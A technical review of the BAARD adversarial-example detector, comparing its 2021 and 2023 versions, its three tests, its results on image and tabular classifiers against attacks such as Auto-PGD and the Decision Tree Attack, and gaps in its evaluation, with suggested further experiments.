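The BAARD detector compares each input with the training data. Its name stands for blocking adversarial examples by testing for applicability, reliability and decidability. The idea comes from cheminformatics, where a model trained on a limited set of compounds may be unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Chemists therefore define an applicability domain, a region around the known compounds, and reject predictions outside it. An adversarial example is an ordinary input altered so that the model gives it a label that doesn't fit the training data around it, and BAARD tests for that mismatch.

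The detector has two versions. The 2021 preprint, *Intriguing Usage of Applicability Domain*, uses bounding boxes and thresholds. *BAARD* (Chang, Dost and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same three questions with standardised scores, angles and a logistic regression. In September 2023, Chang and colleagues replaced the preprint with a revision under the later title, so readers who want the original experiments need the preprint's first version.

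### The three tests in the 2023 version

Suppose the classifier gives the input x the label ŷ. The applicability test asks whether any feature is extreme for that class. It takes the mean μ_j and standard deviation σ_j of each feature over the training examples of class ŷ, and computes

S1 = max_j |x_j − μ_j|/σ_j.

The reliability test asks whether x is near training examples of class ŷ. It draws a random sample of them and measures the angle between x and each example x′:

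D(x, x′) = arccos(x·x′/(‖x‖‖x′‖))/π.

This distance is 0 for two inputs that point in the same direction and 1 for two that point in opposite directions. The paper mistakenly gives its range as 0 to 2π. The score S2 is the average of the k smallest distances.

The decidability test asks whether the model's output for x agrees with its outputs for similar inputs. It samples training examples of every class, finds the k nearest by the same distance and looks up the probability that the model gives ŷ for each. If these probabilities have mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p, and the model gives ŷ a probability of p for x itself, then

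S3 = |p − μ_p|/σ_p.

A logistic regression combines the three scores:

P(adversarial) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁S1 + w₂S2 + w₃S3))).

Suppose a table has two features, and class B has means of 10 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The model labels the input (13, 4) as B. Its features are 1.5 and 1 standard deviations from the means, so S1 = 1.5, which is not unusual. The closest B examples by angle are (12, 5) and (9, 4), about 5.5° and 6.9° away, so S2 ≈ 0.034 with k = 2. If the model gives class B a probability of 0.6 for this input but 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for its three nearest neighbours, then S3 ≈ 3.7, and only the decidability test gives an unusual score.

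One test can detect a change that another misses. If an attacker doubles the input to (26, 8), S2 stays the same because the direction has not changed, but S1 rises to 8.

Angular distance is a strange choice for data with few features. Chang and colleagues say that Euclidean distance suits such data and that cosine similarity is more robust for sparse data with many features. Yet their algorithms use angular distance throughout, and one of their datasets, Banknote, has only four features. If the features are centred on zero, the inputs (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are almost identical but have an angular distance of 0.5.

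BAARD's use of the predicted class in its first two tests is more convincing. Even a tiny perturbation that flips the label makes BAARD compare the input with a different set of training examples. The input will look out of place among those examples if the classes are well separated, but it may look normal in both classes if they overlap.

### What changed from the preprint

The preprint's applicability test puts a bounding box around each class's training values and checks whether the input lies inside. Suppose a feature has mean 10, standard deviation 2 and training values between 4 and 15. The box accepts 14.9 and rejects 15.1, although their z-scores, 2.45 and 2.55, are nearly the same. A standardised score therefore depends less on a single extreme training example than the box does.

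The logistic regression makes a bigger difference because it has to learn its weights from both clean and adversarial examples, whereas a threshold needs only clean data. BAARD's stated aim is to rely on the known training data instead of guessing at unknown attacks. The three scores meet that aim, but the logistic regression that combines them in the 2023 version does not.

The paper does not say which attack supplied the regression's training examples, or whether each attack had its own regression. This matters because the best weight for S3 can change sign. On CIFAR-10 under an L2 attack, the decidability test alone had an AUC below 50% at budgets of 0.6 or more, because the network was so confident in its wrong labels that adversarial images had lower scores than clean ones. A regression fitted to weak attacks would give S3 a positive weight, while one fitted to strong attacks might give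 it a negative weight. If the evaluators fitted a new regression for each attack and budget, the published results are for a detector trained on the same attack and budget it was tested against.

### Access

For tabular data, BAARD needs the training data, the predicted label and a score for each class. Running it takes little computation because the model's outputs for the training examples can be computed beforehand. With the sample sizes chosen for images (1,000 and 5,000), each new input requires one model query and 6,000 distance calculations.

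On images, the 2023 version also needs the network's hidden-layer outputs, taken between the convolutional layers and the fully connected layer. Raw pixels work badly in the applicability test. If a corner pixel is black in every training image of the digit 3, its standard deviation is zero and any noise there gives an enormous score. Pixel scores also change when an image shifts or rotates. Hidden-layer outputs reduce both problems, but a detector that uses them is not a black-box defence.

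Like feature squeezing, the decidability test depends on how an SVM's margin becomes a probability. Chang and colleagues apply a softmax to the model's output but do not explain how they get two numbers from a two-class SVM's single margin.

For a decision tree, the test turns into a vote. The 2023 experiments used default settings, and scikit-learn, which the code requires, by default grows a tree until each leaf holds one class. Every neighbour then has a probability of 0 or 1. If the tree gives a share q of the neighbours the same label as x, the formula reduces to

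S3 = √((1 − q)/q),

which is 0.33 for q = 0.9 and 3 for q = 0.1. When all the neighbours agree, σ_p is zero and the score is undefined, so the code needs an extra rule that the paper does not give. On a network the same test also responds to how confident the model is, so S3 carries different information for the two families.

### Models and data

In the 2023 paper, BAARD protects a convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and SVMs and decision trees on two small tabular datasets, Banknote and Breast Cancer. No model is tested on both images and tabular data, so the effect of the classifier family cannot be separated from the effect of the data.

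The preprint had a better design for this purpose, with neural networks, RBF-kernel SVMs and "Extra-Trees" on each of three tables.

It is unclear whether an "Extra-Tree" was one tree or many. An extremely randomised tree chooses its split thresholds partly at random, and can be used alone or in an ensemble. The experiments used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attack library, whose documentation page *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* lists one wrapper for ExtraTreeClassifier, a single tree, and another for ExtraTreesClassifier, an ensemble. Only the single-tree wrapper has methods for looking up a node's threshold and its left and right branches. The attack on these models, the Decision Tree Attack, moves from node to node. This suggests a single tree but does not prove it, and the README of the code repository, *BAARD*, does not settle the question.

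The 2023 paper calls its tree models decision trees, so they were single trees. Neither version therefore contains a result that is definitely about a tree ensemble. Most people use trees in ensembles, and a result for a single tree may not carry over to a forest.

The README also lists nine prepared tabular datasets, including abalone, HTRU2, phoneme and yeast, and the paper refers readers to the repository for further results. The comparison in the paper uses only two of these datasets, with one SVM and one tree on each.

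### The attacks on each family

All the attacks in the main comparison are defence-unaware.

| Protected model | Attacks in the 2023 comparison | Strength against the undefended model |
|---|---|---|
| Networks on images | Auto-PGD in L∞ and L2, and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack | Strong |
| SVMs on tables | PGD in L∞ | Adequate if the SVM's gradients have not vanished |
| Decision trees on tables | Decision Tree Attack | Can miss much smaller perturbations |

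Chang and colleagues set the low budget high enough for the attack to succeed at least 95% of the time, and the high budget to at least twice the low one. For Auto-PGD, the low L∞ budgets were 0.22 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. They report no budgets for the tabular datasets. If the 95% rule also applied there, PGD was not failing on the SVMs, although its perturbations may have been larger than necessary.

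The attack on the trees is the weakest part. The Decision Tree Attack starts at the leaf that the input reaches, moves up one node and searches the other branch for a leaf with a different label. If it finds one, it changes the features needed to reach it. Otherwise, it moves up again. The first such leaf is close in the tree's structure but may be far in the input space.

For example, suppose a tree first splits feature 1 at 0.50 and assigns everything above 0.50 to class B. For the remaining inputs, it splits feature 2 at 0.90, with class A below and class B above. The input (0.49, 0.10) is in class A. The attack moves up one node and raises feature 2 from 0.10 to just over 0.90, a change of about 0.80. Raising feature 1 by just over 0.01 would have been enough. The applicability test is meant to catch large jumps in a single feature, so BAARD may detect attacks on trees well partly because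 this attack is conspicuous.

### Detection on the two tables

The table below compares BAARD with region-based classification (RC), which takes a vote over random points around the input. The detection rate is the percentage of adversarial records caught when the detector rejects 5% of clean ones.

| Data | Model and budget | BAARD, AUC | RC, AUC | BAARD, detection rate | RC, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
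| Banknote | SVM, low | 96.5 | 79.7 | 87.0 | 46.0 |
| Banknote | SVM, high | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Banknote | Decision tree | 95.9 | 86.4 | 89.9 | 63.4 |
| Breast Cancer | SVM, low | 77.7 | 65.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |
| Breast Cancer | SVM, high | 52.0 | 75.2 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Breast Cancer | Decision tree | 96.8 | 97.2 | 85.8 | 82.6 |

(The original layout is easy to misread. It puts the AUCs on the left and the detection rates on the right, and its tabular columns run from the SVM at the low budget to the SVM at the high budget to the tree. The paper's remark that no detector is reliable against PGD on Breast Cancer fits this reading.)

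On Banknote, BAARD does well on both models. On Breast Cancer, it does well on the tree but poorly on the SVM. At the high budget, its AUC on the SVM is 52.0%, which is close to guessing, and its detection rate is 7.6%, barely above the 5% that random rejection would achieve. At the low budget, if PGD fooled the SVM on at least 95% of records, then at least 73% of all records both fooled the SVM and got past BAARD.

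BAARD has the higher AUC in four of the six comparisons with RC, and its detection rate is higher in five and equal in the sixth. Some of the differences are too small to matter. Chang and colleagues repeated their experiments five times, but the table gives no measure of spread. In a test with 100 clean and 100 adversarial records, the standard error would be about 4 points for an AUC near 50% and a little over 1 point for one near 97%. The two AUCs for the Breast Cancer tree are therefore indistinguishable.

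Oddly, a larger budget helps BAARD on Banknote but hurts it on Breast Cancer. Perhaps the larger perturbation moves a Breast Cancer record right into the other class. Its features, its neighbours and the SVM's output would then all be typical of the predicted label, so BAARD would have nothing to detect. It would also be doubtful whether the original label still applied. For images, the paper reports checking that a person could still recognise the original class, but no such check exists for a row of cell measurements. Separate scores for BAARD's three tests on each tabular dataset would help to test this explanation, but the paper gives them only for images.

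The SVM and the tree faced different attacks, so the gap between them on Breast Cancer, 19 points at the low budget and 45 at the high one, does not prove that BAARD suits trees better. PGD can change every feature by a moderate amount, while the Decision Tree Attack changes a few features and may change them a lot.

### Detection on images

The image results come from five attacks on each dataset: Auto-PGD in two norms, each at two budgets, and Carlini-Wagner. This table summarises the AUCs for BAARD and three detectors that work only on some models or data.

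| Detector | MNIST, average | MNIST, lowest | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAARD | 96.2 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 70.2 |
| The Odds Are Odd | 97.4 | 95.7 | 87.9 | 67.4 |
| Feature squeezing | 83.1 | 68.1 | 86.9 | 70.7 |
| ML-LOO | 90.6 | 60.0 | 78.2 | 58.6 |

BAARD roughly matches the best of these specialised detectors and is reportedly much faster than The Odds Are Odd and ML-LOO. It works best against large perturbations, with an AUC of 100.0% against the high-budget L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.4% for The Odds Are Odd. It is weaker against small perturbations. With 5% of clean images rejected, it caught 35.4% of the low-budget L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% of the low-budget L2 attacks, while The Odds Are Odd caught more than 95% of both.

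All the clean images in these experiments were ones the network labelled correctly. A clean image that the network mislabels is likely to fail the same tests as an adversarial one, because it also sits among examples of another class. Rejecting it may well be useful, but BAARD will probably reject more than 5% of images in normal use.

### How the preprint counted success

In the preprint, a flagged adversarial input counted as correct. That is reasonable for a detector, but the resulting score means little without the rejection rate on clean inputs. The rule also favours a detector over region-based classification, which labels every input by a vote and never rejects any. Suppose an attack produces 100 adversarial records, BAARD flags 80 and the vote restores the right label on 75. BAARD would rank first, although its users would get 80 refusals and users of region-based classification would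 get 75 correct answers.

On tabular data, the preprint's BAARD ranked ahead of MagNet, but the lead was not statistically significant. The preprint is therefore weak evidence for preferring BAARD to a detector based on autoencoders. It also does not show that the two are equally good, because it had only nine combinations of classifier family and dataset, and a simple two-sided sign test on nine comparisons needs at least eight wins to reach the usual 5% level.

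The 2023 comparison leaves out MagNet and again includes feature squeezing only for images, so region-based classification is the only defence compared with BAARD on tabular data.

### The adaptive attack

Chang and colleagues deserve credit for attacking their own detector. They first considered adding a loss for each test to the loss for the classifier, but decided that the tests were not differentiable and that approximate gradients tend to fail when there are several such terms. They instead chose a target t, the nearest suitable training example in the space that BAARD uses, and made the altered input x′ resemble it. Apart from signs, the attack minimises

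MSE(f(x′), f(t)) + c · MSE(x′, t),

where MSE is the mean squared error and f is the network's output. The first term makes the output look like the target's, to get past the decidability test without excessive confidence. The second moves the input towards the target, to get past the other two tests, and c sets the balance.

With c = 1, the attack fooled the classifier and could get past the applicability test or the decidability test, but not all three tests together. The BAARD paper concludes that the detector is robust to this attack in both the L∞ and L2 norms. The experiment covered only networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

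A better attack would probably do more damage. As printed, the second term compares the inputs, while for images BAARD compares hidden-layer values. Two images can differ in most of their pixels and still have similar hidden-layer values, so an attack that matched those values directly would use its budget more efficiently.

The tests are also easier to differentiate than the authors suggest. In a targeted attack the predicted class is fixed in advance. If the attacker also holds the list of neighbours fixed for a few steps, all three scores have gradients almost everywhere. The attacker could then minimise

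−log p_t(x′) + λ(w₁S1 + w₂S2 + w₃S3),

where p_t is the probability of the target class, and update the neighbours from time to time.

The MNIST results also fail a simple check. The plotted L∞ budgets run up to about 1, which lets an attacker replace the image with any other, including a clean image of a different digit. BAARD should accept that image, so a working adaptive attack should bring its AUC down to about 50% or lower. If BAARD still detects the attack at that budget, the attack has failed to find a solution that exists. The paper also shows that on CIFAR-10, with c = 100 and a very large budget, the altered image becomes indistinguishable from the target.

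One sentence in the preprint is about accuracy under an adaptive attack, but it cites a paper on MagNet. The sentence could describe either BAARD or MagNet, so it should not count as evidence for BAARD's robustness.

### Later tests

A literature search found no independent test of BAARD. The closest study, *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025), tested other detectors on four tree ensembles and two neural networks. All six models used the same two tables, one of electric-vehicle charging sessions and one of readings from a simulated clean room. The attacks came from a surrogate network.

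One of the detectors is a version of feature squeezing that rounds each feature to 16 levels. The next table gives its F1 score under one of the gradient attacks. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and its maximum is 1.

| Protected model | Clean room | Charging sessions |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.794 | 0.143 |
| LightGBM | 0.635 | 0.161 |
| Smaller neural network (MLP) | 0.458 | 0.110 |
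| CatBoost | 0.313 | 0.158 |
| Deeper neural network (DNN) | 0.265 | 0.168 |
| Random forest | 0.140 | 0.159 |

On the clean-room data, the detector works far better on XGBoost than on the random forest, although both are tree ensembles. On the charging data, it performs poorly on every model. Part of the variation may come from using one fixed threshold for all six, but the results show that a good score on one tree model is weak evidence of a good score on another.

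Meskini and colleagues left out statistical detectors that compare inputs with the training data, because sensors drift and conditions change. The same objection applies to BAARD. If a sensor's readings shift by three standard deviations after a repair, the applicability test will give high scores to ordinary records.

### Which claims stand

Chang and colleagues claim in their abstract that BAARD works with any classification model and is not limited to specific attacks. The first claim is largely right about what BAARD can run on when the data are tabular. It needs no gradient or hidden layer for such data, and it ran on SVMs and decision trees, which most of its competitors could not protect. Chang and colleagues were also right that research on detectors had neglected these models. On images, the claim holds only for networks with suitable hidden layers, unless someone supplies the features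 in another way.

BAARD does not protect all classifiers equally well. On Breast Cancer at the low budget, the 2023 version's detection rates were 21.8% for the SVM and 85.8% for the tree. On a University of Auckland page, however, the first author wrote that the approach "performs equally well on blocking adversarial examples from various models". This seems to describe the earlier, black-box version, whose few comparisons could hardly establish equality.

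The evidence supports the narrower claim that BAARD detects several attacks on image networks designed without knowledge of the defence, and that it worked well on an SVM and a single decision tree for one small tabular dataset. Its robustness to attackers who know about it is unproven for neural networks and untested for the other classifier families.

The following experiments would do most to settle the rest, roughly in order of importance:

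1. **Adaptive attacks on every family.** For SVMs and trees, the evaluator can use the methods described earlier for attacking a model and its detector together. On an image network, the attack should match hidden-layer values and try many settings of c.
2. **A regression that has not seen the test attack.** The evaluator should fit the weights on one attack at one budget, keep them fixed and test on the others.
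3. **Real tree ensembles.** A random forest and XGBoost should join the network and the SVM on the same tables, with LT-Attack or the exact program in place of the Decision Tree Attack.
4. **One shared attack.** HopSkipJump on every model would show whether the gap on Breast Cancer comes from the models or from the attacks.
5. **Stronger rivals on tables.** MagNet and a rounding version of feature squeezing can both run there.
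6. **Images without access to the protected model.** BAARD could take its features from a separate network and protect an SVM or a forest on MNIST, which would make it a black-box defence on images too.
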